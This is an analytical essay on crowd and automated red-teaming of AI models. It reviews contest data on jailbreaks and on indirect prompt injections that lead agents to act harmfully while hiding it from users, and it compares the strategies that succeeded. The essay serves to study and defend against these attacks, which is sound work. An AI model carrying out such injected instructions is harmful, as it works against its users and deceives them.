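For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States to attack its models. Of these, 307 came through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations and could complete at least ten an hour. The Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

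Each worker chatted with a model and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (failure) to 4 (very successful). Workers made 38,961 attacks and reported success in about 35% of them.

That percentage depends heavily on who does the rating. Anthropic had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations that the workers had already rated. Agreement between the workers and reviewers was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to "success" or "failure" raised this to 0.49.

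The crowd found things the researchers had not expected, including subtle ways of drawing out misinformation. Attacks that sought advice on non-violent wrongdoing, such as lying and cheating, succeeded more often than the other common types. No worker tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's staff, experimenting informally, found a class of successful attacks in which the model plays a character. These attacks were missing from the crowd's data.

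The terms of the job may explain some of these gaps. The instructions didn't mention code, because the researchers wanted to leave room for creativity. Payment per task also rewarded speed, and some workers kept reusing the same template with different words.

### The public contests of 2023

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, could attack chatbots from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised the event, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House article, Mislove (2023) calls it the first public event of its kind.

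The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 participants, who held 17,469 conversations, or about eight each. SeedAI flew in 220 of them, students from 18 states. Its founder, Austin Carson, argued to KQED for going beyond the companies' own testers because people from different backgrounds speak and reason differently. Participants competed for points, such as 20 for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people.

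Contestants submitted 2,702 conversations as successes. According to ITPro Today, the final report concluded that the chatbots were hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easily made false statements. CyberScoop judged that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. Both accounts can be true if false statements count as a safety failure. They also suggest that laypeople can find some faults just by asking ordinary questions.

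A second DEF CON contest the next year was harder because participants had to find flaws that the developer had not already disclosed in the model card, a document that describes what a model should and shouldn't be able to do. The winner of the prize for the best single submission wrote about it in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. CSET is an AI policy research centre at Georgetown University, so the winner was probably not new to the subject.

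HackAPrompt, an online contest held in 2023, had a clearer test of success. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten challenges, in which a model had an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence. Contestants had to make it produce a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead, which a computer could check. Shorter attacks scored more points. More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed for $37,500 in prizes.

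Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, although the organisers had believed the challenges were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. On the practice page, 7.7% of about 560,000 attempts worked. The rate was 83.2% for the roughly 42,000 formal entries, because people mostly entered attacks they had already tested. A success rate therefore means little unless it is clear what counts as an attempt.

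Adversarial Nibbler, a contest also held in 2023, targeted image generators rather than text models (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). It asked people for descriptions that looked harmless but led an image generator to produce something violent, sexual or hateful. The contest offered no cash, only a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop. Of the 214 people who tried it, 88 submitted entries. Five raters from a team of 14 professionals checked each entry.

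One strategy was to describe everyday things that look like something the generator should refuse to draw. Like drawing on a beard or building a wooden rocket launcher, this requires knowing how things look but nothing about how the model works. Quaye and colleagues set up the contest because they expected human creativity to suit this kind of problem, and because automated testing tends to miss harms that are not obvious. They did not include an automated attacker for comparison.

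### Attacks on AI agents

More recent contests have targeted agents, which are models that can take actions, such as sending an email or buying something. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the largest, which Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800. The UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest.

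The contest covered 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the agent acted as a medical clerk, and contestants tried to make it disclose another patient's records. An AI judge assessed each attack first, and experts from the British and American government institutes decided appeals. Contestants could win prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to succeed.

Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once in 29. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of task. Measured by session rather than by attempt, attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, and attacks planted in material the agent would read, such as a log file, succeeded 27.1% of the time. A misleading sign placed in front of a robot is also a planted attack, because the robot takes it in from its surroundings.

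Gray Swan's follow-up contest focused on planted attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models over three weeks. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from its user. A program checked what the agent had done, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether its reply gave the attack away.

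Of the 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates probably overstate the danger of a single planted message, because contestants could read the agent's whole conversation beforehand and the organisers had asked companies to switch off their separate safety filters. But successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants had not run out of attacks that worked.

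Many of those successful attacks were copies, though. One template, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A contest with thousands of successes may have found far fewer separate weaknesses.

### A few people do most of the work

In Anthropic's study, about 50 of the 324 workers made 80% of the attacks. Some workers were also much more effective than others. Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 of 464 contestants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes, an even more uneven split.

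If the 50 people who made the most attempts also had the most successes, they averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the others averaged 79 attempts and two or three successes. Their success rate would then have been no higher than anyone else's, and they would have had more successes because they made more attempts. They may also have chosen harder targets, which would hide a difference in skill.

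Skill, or luck, matters more for the rarest finds. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with little change. Four contestants each supplied one family alone, and nine people contributed to the fifth. A random group of 20 from the 464 contestants would have had about a 16% chance of including any of those four.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13 months of records from Crucible, a free website where people try to break protected language models. The records covered 1,674 users and 30 challenges. The median user made 18 attempts and tried two challenges, and 41.1% of users solved nothing. One user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total.

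### How many were laypeople?

These eight exercises had about 10,000 participants in total, counting people once for each exercise they joined. The organisers published very little about the participants' training.

| Exercise | Participants | What is known about their skills |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | 324 | Education of 115 of them, but not their expertise |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | Included 220 invited students |
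| HackAPrompt, 2023 | More than 2,800 | University affiliations of four winners |
| Adversarial Nibbler, 2023 | 214 | Publicity aimed at academics |
| Crucible, 2024–25 | 1,674 | Activity on the website only |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | Organisers call them "expert red-teamers" |
| Contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025 | More than 500 | "Highly skilled to largely inexperienced" |
| Gray Swan follow-up, published 2026 | 464 | "Varying levels of red-teaming experience" |

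Nobody has published a count of how many participants in any of these exercises were laypeople, meaning people without training in machine learning or security. Anthropic's crowdworkers probably come closest, because they joined to do paid online work and not out of an interest in hacking. Even they were not typical Americans, since about two-thirds of those who answered a survey had a college degree, twice the national share.

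The contests attracted people who wanted to try breaking AI. Some were novices who made a few attempts and left, others were hobbyists who had learned by practice, and a few were skilled regulars. The contests recorded how active people were but not their occupations, so someone with 5,000 attempts could be a security engineer or a retired teacher. The teacher would still be a layperson but, after that much practice, no longer a novice. The success of prolific contestants is therefore weak evidence about how people who have never tried would do.

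Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to sort the attempts by strategy, and the success rates hint at how much technical knowledge helps. Attacks that imitated the internal formatting of a conversation, which takes some technical knowledge, succeeded 4.0% of the time. Two strategies that take no such knowledge had different results: appeals to emotion succeeded 1.6% of the time, and promises and threats succeeded 4.0% of the time. Most attempts mixed several strategies, and different people favoured different ones, so these figures can't isolate the effect of knowledge. They do suggest that people without technical knowledge can sometimes succeed.

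### People against automated search

The closest comparison of people with machines is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users talking a model into breaking its rules). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through. When Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

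The researchers generated some attacks using gradients and others using a model trained by trial and error. In a third method, which they call search, a language model rewrote earlier attempts based on how well each had done. They also held an online contest for more than 500 people, with main prizes from $250 to $8,000 and $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Contestants didn't know whether a defence was in place.

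The contest and the search overlapped in 29 scenarios, each pairing a model and a defence with a particular task.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| The other two contestants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

In nine scenarios, the search failed but at least one person succeeded. There was no scenario in which only the search succeeded, so for this set of tasks it exposed no weaknesses that people had missed.

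This comparison favours the crowd more than any individual. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, but the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Repeating the search should also help, and Nasr and colleagues expect it to help significantly. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 90% with two runs and 99% with four. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others.

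The best contestant beat the search by only about two scenarios. Just three people tried all 29, and they didn't put equal effort into each. The result is good evidence that a large, motivated crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses. It doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search, and two of the three people who could be compared with it directly did not.

Per-attempt success rates are an even worse basis for comparison. Contestants attacking Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 28.8% of attempts when it had no defence and 43.7% when it had a defence called Spotlighting. The rate may have been higher because different people attacked each version, or because contestants reused an attack they already knew would work, rather than because the defence made the model weaker.

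### Why gradients work better on pictures than on text

Nasr and colleagues point out that, under the usual rule that an attacker may change an image only slightly, simple gradient attacks break the defences of image classifiers far more reliably than any person could.

Text doesn't allow the tiny adjustments that make those attacks work on pictures. An attacker has to replace one word or part of a word with another, and the model's answer may then change a lot or not at all. One well-known gradient method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. The search attack used at most 800 queries per scenario, and contestants as a group generally needed fewer than that attack did.

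Gradient attacks can still work against language models. Nasr and colleagues got past one jailbreak defence 96% of the time with gradients, compared with 98% for the attacker trained by trial and error. But they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, and generally recommend methods that work directly with words, including human testing.

### The case for automation

Mulla and colleagues analyzed the Crucible data and reached a different conclusion. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand. Full automation succeeded 76.9% of the time, and a mix of automated and manual work succeeded 63.1% of the time.

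Here "automated" usually means that a person wrote a program to send many attempts, so the comparison is between people with and without tools. Someone who can write such a program probably has more technical skill to begin with.

Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Mulla and colleagues had no direct record of who used a program, so they inferred it partly from the number and timing of requests. A user who gave up after three tries would therefore almost always count as manual. Programs make it easy to keep trying, and that persistence could explain much of the 22-percentage-point gap.

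Another bias they acknowledge is that users have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve in a few minutes, so automation is more common on the hard ones. This also complicates their finding that manual solutions were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones.

The results for individual challenges suggest that manual and automated attacks can each succeed where the other fails, although the numbers are small. On two challenges, about half of the 38 or so users who used automation succeeded, while none of the 21 or so who worked by hand did. On another, seven people succeeded by hand, and the two who used automation failed. Mulla and colleagues suggest that programs are better at trying many variations and people are better at creative leaps, so they recommend having people find a promising idea and programs explore it. Their timings don't always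 fit this explanation, since manual solvers were faster on some challenges that seemed to require systematic search.

A simpler argument for automation is that manual red-teaming takes skilled people, planning and a lot of time, whereas software can test continuously. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) makes this argument, but also favours combining manual and automated testing. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that the field has no standard definition of success, and gives this as a reason to keep human judgement involved.

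Automated attackers can exploit a badly chosen measure of success. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating the same text many times, which revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. Human contestants also look for loopholes, as Anthropic's template-fillers did.

### Whether AI attackers run out of ideas

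*Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a public online game in which players try to get a password out of a language model. Each player has to enter the password to reach the next level, so the game confirms every success without a judge. The paper argues that the players' attacks are valuable for their variety, which is hard to match with automated attackers based on language models.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured one way in which the variety of attacks can shrink. Automated attackers produced new attacks over 24 rounds, and the researchers matched each new attack to the most similar one from the previous round. In one set of rounds, 13.4% of new attacks matched a successful attack, compared with 9.3% expected by chance. In the first 12 rounds, the observed share was 1.28 to 1.57 times the expected share, depending on the set-up.

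Staying close to past successes makes sense for the attacker, because attacks in those rounds that resembled an earlier success worked about 13 percentage points more often than the rest. But a red team wants to find every kind of weakness, and an attacker that keeps returning to one kind may leave others untested.

Human attackers, like automated ones, can narrow to a few attacks that work. In Gray Swan's follow-up contest, successes against some models rose sharply at certain points, probably because contestants had found an effective attack and reused it. Nobody has yet measured the variety of human and automated attacks on the same scale, so it is unclear which narrows faster.

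The comparisons that favour people are also becoming outdated. The search that broke 69% of the scenarios used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and the best models of late 2026 are much more capable. Dziemian and colleagues mention that developers already use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, to evaluate frontier models. A new contest would have to give a current AI attacker and a human crowd the same scenarios and comparable budgets, and count the weaknesses that only one of them found.

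### The difference a physical scene makes

None of these contests used a camera. The closest were eight scenarios in Gray Swan's follow-up, in which agents operated a computer from screenshots. The screenshots were always sharp and seen straight on, and contestants didn't have to build anything or stand in front of a sensor.

They could also try again immediately, as children can at an online age check. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, a success took 29 attempts on average. If each attempt takes 20 seconds to type, that is about ten minutes' work. If each attempt takes five minutes because the attacker has to change costume and walk up to a camera, 29 attempts take almost two and a half hours. Persistence distinguished the top contestants, and it would take far more time in a physical attack.

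However, physical tricks may need fewer attempts. All eight Marines got past the Squad X robot, apparently on their first try, while 41% of Crucible's users never solved a challenge. The robot was an unfinished prototype and Crucible's puzzles were hard by design, so the contrast doesn't show that physical deception is easier. It does mean that success rates from typed attacks can't be used to predict how laypeople with cardboard and paint would do.

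## The case for recruiting inventive laypeople, premise by premise

The argument for putting laypeople on red teams has five premises:

1. Cheap physical tricks defeat some fielded systems.
2. Robustness benchmarks did not reveal these weaknesses.
3. Testers were short of ideas, not computing power.
4. Inventive laypeople supply ideas that specialists and automated search do not.
5. Frontier models are open to similar surprises.

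If all five premises are true, developers of frontier models have good reason to recruit inventive laypeople. These laypeople can have other useful skills, so an infantry scout counts as one.

### What a few good cases can support

A few solid cases are enough to show that low-tech tricks defeat some deployed systems. A reporter watched a traffic cone immobilise a robotaxi, a handcart of phones turned a street red on Google Maps, and a strip of tape made a Tesla read 35 mph as 85. The Marines' success is a weaker example because their robot was still a prototype.

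Anecdotes can't establish a rate, though, because people mostly retell the tricks that worked, and a developer needs a rate to set a budget. Suppose a red team costs $100,000 and uncovers a trick that would cost the company $5,000 each time somebody used it. The company comes out ahead if fixing the fault prevents more than 20 uses, but it can't predict from a single documented success whether people would use the trick that often.

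A weaker version of the premise about benchmarks is true. The developers of these systems would not have learned about the weaknesses from a good benchmark score, and a benchmark can include a trick only after somebody has thought of it.

### Whether testers were short of ideas

More computing power would not have helped the Squad X engineers if they had spent it on small changes to pictures of walking Marines. But the story doesn't show that the engineers couldn't have imagined a Marine who rolls or hides. Root's game gave eight people a clear goal and permission to be silly. The engineers might have done just as well with the same afternoon and rules, but nobody ran that comparison.

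In other cases the idea was already public. News reports had named disguises as a way round Australia's age checks before the ban took effect, and Ofcom found British services that had left out recommended protections. Those companies needed a reason to act on a known weakness. A red team can supply one by showing that the trick works, but that doesn't take an inventive person. McAfee's tape fits the premise even less well, since the company's researchers arrived at this simple trick by working from computed stickers.

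SABER, a DARPA programme to red-team military AI, is based on a different diagnosis. Its manager, Bastian, argues in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that most academic work ignores both physical attacks and the full system around the model, and that the US military has no testing ground for work on either. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says that attention has been "overly focused on the model". If he is right, testers mainly lacked complete systems to attack and somewhere to attack them, and laypeople without access to a complete system would be no better off.

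### Soldiers, crowdworkers and specialists

The Marines were trained soldiers, and approaching an enemy unseen is part of an infantryman's job. They had also watched the robot's training for six days. Their success supports recruiting people whose practical skills suit the system under test, such as a store detective for a shop's cameras or a taxi driver for a robotaxi. It is much weaker evidence for recruiting people for their general inventiveness.

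*Beat the Machine* provides better evidence about ordinary people. In 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid Mechanical Turk workers to find web pages that fooled two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. The researchers compared the results with a standard check, in which people inspect a random sample of pages spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' pages |
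|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

About a quarter of the errors the workers found were severe, meaning the classifier was completely confident that an offensive page was harmless. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* calls such confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". They are hard to find by ordinary checking because developers usually ask people to review only the cases where a model is unsure. The errors the workers found also formed patterns that another model could learn.

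The comparison somewhat overstates how well the workers did. They could see the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, so the percentages may leave out many pages they tried and dropped. More importantly, the baseline was random sampling, not specialists or a search program. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public challenge in 2020 that rewarded people for finding pictures that image classifiers got wrong. That task is closer to machine perception but still involved no physical scene.

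The evidence that laypeople add anything to the work of specialists is thin. Anthropic's staff found a class of attacks that its crowdworkers had missed. *Organization Matters* (2025) notes that effective manual red-teaming takes knowledge of the subject and a deep understanding of how to probe a model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) concludes from work at Microsoft that attackers don't need gradients and that the human element is crucial. That supports using people as well as programs, but the people on Microsoft's team are professionals.

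### Odd ideas from AI agents

AI agents can now produce strange ideas very cheaply. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes an automated attacker that rewrites prompts from the viewpoint of either a red-teaming expert or a regular user. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) adds an interface where people draft the personas and an AI model helps turn them into attacks. A developer could use such a tool to get suggestions from a thousand simulated laypeople without recruiting anyone.

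*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) cites work that found automated attacks limited in creativity and coverage, but AI has improved a great deal since then. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Models like these may also be able to think of low-tech tricks like the cardboard box.

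The Marines' cardboard box story is probably in the training data, which makes the models' inventiveness hard to judge. A model that suggests a cardboard box may be repeating that story. To test whether a model can invent a trick, researchers would need a perception system that nobody has published a trick for.

Physical testing also removes much of the advantage of cheap ideas. If an agent generates 500 suggestions for $5, but trying each one in front of a camera costs $100, testing them all costs $50,000. The valuable skill is then picking the 20 worth trying. People might be better at that because they know how a street or a shop works, or the agent might be better because it has more information about recognisers, but nobody has measured which is better.

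### Surprises in frontier models

Written signs can mislead general-purpose models with vision, but there is little evidence on whether boxes and paint would hide anything from the latest models. For a chatbot without a camera, contests in which people typed attacks are better evidence than the Marines' story, though nobody knows how many of the successful contestants were laypeople.

The least certain premise is therefore that laypeople contribute something specialists and automated attacks don't, and the conclusion depends on it. The evidence justifies a modest trial of laypeople alongside the other two, but not cutting either one to fund it.

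### The army's professional enemies

Armies have long paid people to play the enemy. The U.S. Army maintains several full-time opposing forces. It wants them to be "dynamic and uncompromising" and studies foreign armies to keep them realistic. One of these opposing forces, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, fights visiting brigades in the Mojave Desert with simulated ammunition and real radio jamming.

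The regiment tests people and habits along with equipment. In Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* (2026), its officers say that jamming rarely silences a visiting unit completely. The visitors switch to backup radios, but their decisions slow down, and the regiment then defeats their scattered units one at a time. A test of the radios alone would have recorded a successful switch to the backup. Similarly, a test of a recogniser alone would not reveal that a school principal hadn't seen an alert's cancellation.

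Constant practice is the main reason for the regiment's success, according to Breaking Defense. Captain Jake Thomas, who heads its information-warfare section, has spent seven years there and fights eight to ten simulated battles a year, or roughly 60 so far. The Ukrainian drone operators who "wiped out two NATO battalions in a single exercise day," according to DroneXL (2026), were also experienced.

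These examples support recruiting outsiders, but not recruiting novices. A developer that keeps its best laypeople for years will end up with a practised team, something like the regiment, whose members may share the same habits. Adding newcomers to each round would guard against that. The army also updates the opponents it trains against. Army Times (2026) reports that a company set up in Germany in December 2025 plays the enemy using drones and tactics modelled on modern conflict.

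### SABER's attack teams

SABER applies the idea of an opposing force to AI. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated attacks on it in operational settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that laboratory researchers usually have complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings, which a real enemy would not have.

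The two-year programme has "blue teams", which supply working systems, and a red team that tries to defeat them. The red team draws on companies, research centres, government bodies and military operators. It will attack a self-driving ground vehicle for nine months and then a drone for another nine, with four field experiments on each. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says each experiment will last at least seven days and the red team will have four levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none.

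Bastian's slides also contain a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

*R* = 1 ÷ (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and money spent creating the attack, put on a common scale, and the three weights *θ* add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal and a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h. A sophisticated attack that slows it to 5 km/h has a *P* of 0.25, and if *T* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.5, *R* is about 2.2. A crude trick that slows it only to 10 km/h has a *P* of 0.5, but if *T* and *C* are both 0.05, *R* is 5.

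Unlike most academic measures of attacks, a formula that includes cost therefore gives credit to cheap tricks. But with these weights, doing nothing would score 3 and beat the sophisticated attack, because it costs nothing and takes no time. Anyone who borrows the formula should require a minimum effect before scoring an attack, or give *P* much more weight.

SABER is a poor model for recruiting the public. Participants in the field experiments need a SECRET clearance, and when a bidder asked about crowdsourcing, DARPA replied that on-site testing made it "tough". SABER also excludes language models and other foundation models. It is too early to learn from its results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4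 million contract in May to develop physical attacks.

### What a sound programme would need

Testers need the complete system, including its sensors, decision rules, memory and human operators. Operators who know about a test will be more alert than usual, while those who don't may respond as if the threat were real. After Kenwood, nobody should test a school's gun detector while its alerts can still reach the police. The developer can tell the operators that tests will happen sometime that month, without giving the day, and block the alerts from going beyond them.

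*Reality Check* (2025) treats public red-teaming as a complement to expert and automated testing, and recommends recruiting people with varied backgrounds. Their motives should vary too, because children, activists and soldiers had different goals and so looked for different failures. A team working only for prize money may not think like a protester who wants to stop a car.

Before testing starts, the organisers have to define what counts as a failure. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives this advice for tests of AI models and adds that a model also fails when it refuses a legitimate request. The equivalent in machine perception is a false alarm or a needless stop. Unless the organisers count those, a developer could appear to fix every missed detection by making the system react to everything.

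How people are paid affects which errors they look for. Attenberg and colleagues first offered a bonus for any page that fooled the classifier, and many workers submitted easy, harmless errors or claimed that correct classifications were wrong to collect it. The researchers then divided the task by type of error and raised the bonus with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. A physical programme could pay a flat hourly wage for recording every attempt and a bonus only for a new kind of failure, with a larger bonus if the failure could cause serious harm. Participants would then gain little by copying one another's successful tricks.

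The rest of the programme protects people:

- **Legal protection:** The developer should promise in writing not to sue or report testers who follow the rules. It can't give permission on behalf of other people, so tests belong on its own systems and on closed sites, not on public roads.
- **Consent and care:** Participants should know what they may see, what the cameras record and when the developer will delete it. They should be able to stop without losing their wage. *Reality Check* warns that red-teaming can expose people to violent or toxic content, so anyone who does that work needs breaks and support.
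- **Minors:** Children are the obvious testers for an age check, but adults can do much of the work. People aged 19 to 24 can test a system that is supposed to ask everyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. If a question can only be answered with children, both the parent and the child should agree, there should be nothing unsuitable behind the check, and pay should not depend on getting past it.
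- **Private disclosure:** Testers should report a weakness to the developer first and publish after an agreed period, perhaps 90 days. SABER requires DARPA's approval before any publication, which suits secret military work but would let a company bury an embarrassing result. Some products can't be repaired quickly, as with the older Teslas, and a public account of those should stay general.

### When to stop looking

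A red team can estimate how often further testing will turn up something new, though it can't prove that it has found everything. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking Enigma codes. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to see, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, treating each kind of fault as a species.

The method needs only two numbers, the total number of reports, *n*, and the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, *f*₁:

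chance that the next report is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*

If 60 of 400 reports are of kinds seen only once, the chance that the next report is of a new kind is about 60 ÷ 400, or 15%. This works because a report drawn at random from the 400 has a 15% chance of being one of those 60, whose kinds do not appear among the other 399. *STADS* cites a proof that the mean squared error of this estimate is below 1/*n* for *n* reports, so the typical error for 400 reports is less than five percentage points.

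*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the same estimate to assess the risk that remains after testing. The estimate can also help a developer decide whether to keep paying for reports. At 15%, the team can expect one new kind in about every seven reports, so if each report costs $300, a new kind costs about $2,000. If the chance falls to 1%, that cost rises to $30,000.

The calculation assumes that every report is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of kinds. That is a reasonable approximation for a program that feeds random inputs to software, but people copy each other. Suppose 200 of the 400 reports came from participants repeating one popular trick. Without them, the estimate would be 60 ÷ 200, or 30%, so the copying halved the estimate and made the search look more complete than it was. Paying only for new kinds makes the search look less complete than it is, because participants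 stop reporting repeats and almost every kind then appears once. Paying participants a wage to record every attempt reduces that problem.

Attackers cause more trouble for the estimate because they adapt. When a developer fixes the common failures, attackers look for others, so the old mix of failures no longer describes what they will try. The 15% also applies to the next report from the same testers, not to the chance that an attacker will succeed. A kind of failure that makes up 0.1% of reports could account for every real attack once a criminal discovers it. The estimate also depends on how finely the organisers divide failures into kinds.

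A developer can check the estimate by bringing in new people. If about 15% of their reports describe new kinds of fault, the first group's figure was reasonable. If 40% do, the first group was running out of ideas while there were still new kinds of fault to find. The developer should also start a new count after any major change to the system.

### A comparison at equal cost

An experiment could test directly whether laypeople find failures that others miss. Three groups would get the same budget and attack the same system, one with no publicly known tricks against it. The first group would be laypeople, and the second would be specialists in machine learning and security. In the third, an AI agent would propose attacks and analyse the results, and a technician would carry out its instructions.

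The budget has to include the site as well as wages. The table shows how many hours of testing $60,000 would buy at invented hourly prices of $25 for laypeople, $150 for specialists, $10 for the agent's computing, $40 for the technician and $100 for the site.

| Group | Hours at a physical site | Hours on a screen, with no site or technician |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 480 | 2,400 |
| Specialists | 240 | 400 |
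| AI agent | 400 | 6,000 |

In on-screen testing, the agent gets 15 times as many hours as the specialists, but at a physical site it gets less than twice as many, and fewer than the laypeople. The best group for red-teaming chatbots could therefore differ from the best group for cameras, even if each group's ideas were as good for one as for the other.

All three groups would get the same briefing and access. Staff would record every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, and repeat each success ten times with the trick and ten times without it, a check that the Marines' story lacks. Judges would sort the system's failures by type without knowing which group had reported them. The main result would be the number of serious failure types that only one group found, since a group could find many failures and still add nothing to what the others found.

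The group of laypeople would have to be large. If one person in 100 can find a rare failure, a group of 50 has about a 40% chance of including such a person, and it takes 300 people to raise the chance to 95%. But if 300 people shared 480 hours, each would get only about an hour and a half. The organisers could give half of the hours to many newcomers and half to a few people who return every week, which would show whether being new to the task or having practice matters more.

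If the agent found everything that the laypeople found, developers could skip recruiting laypeople. If the laypeople found serious failures that both other groups missed, that would be the first direct evidence for the argument. Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment on a different kind of system, because someone with good ideas for fooling a shop camera may have none for fooling a delivery robot.
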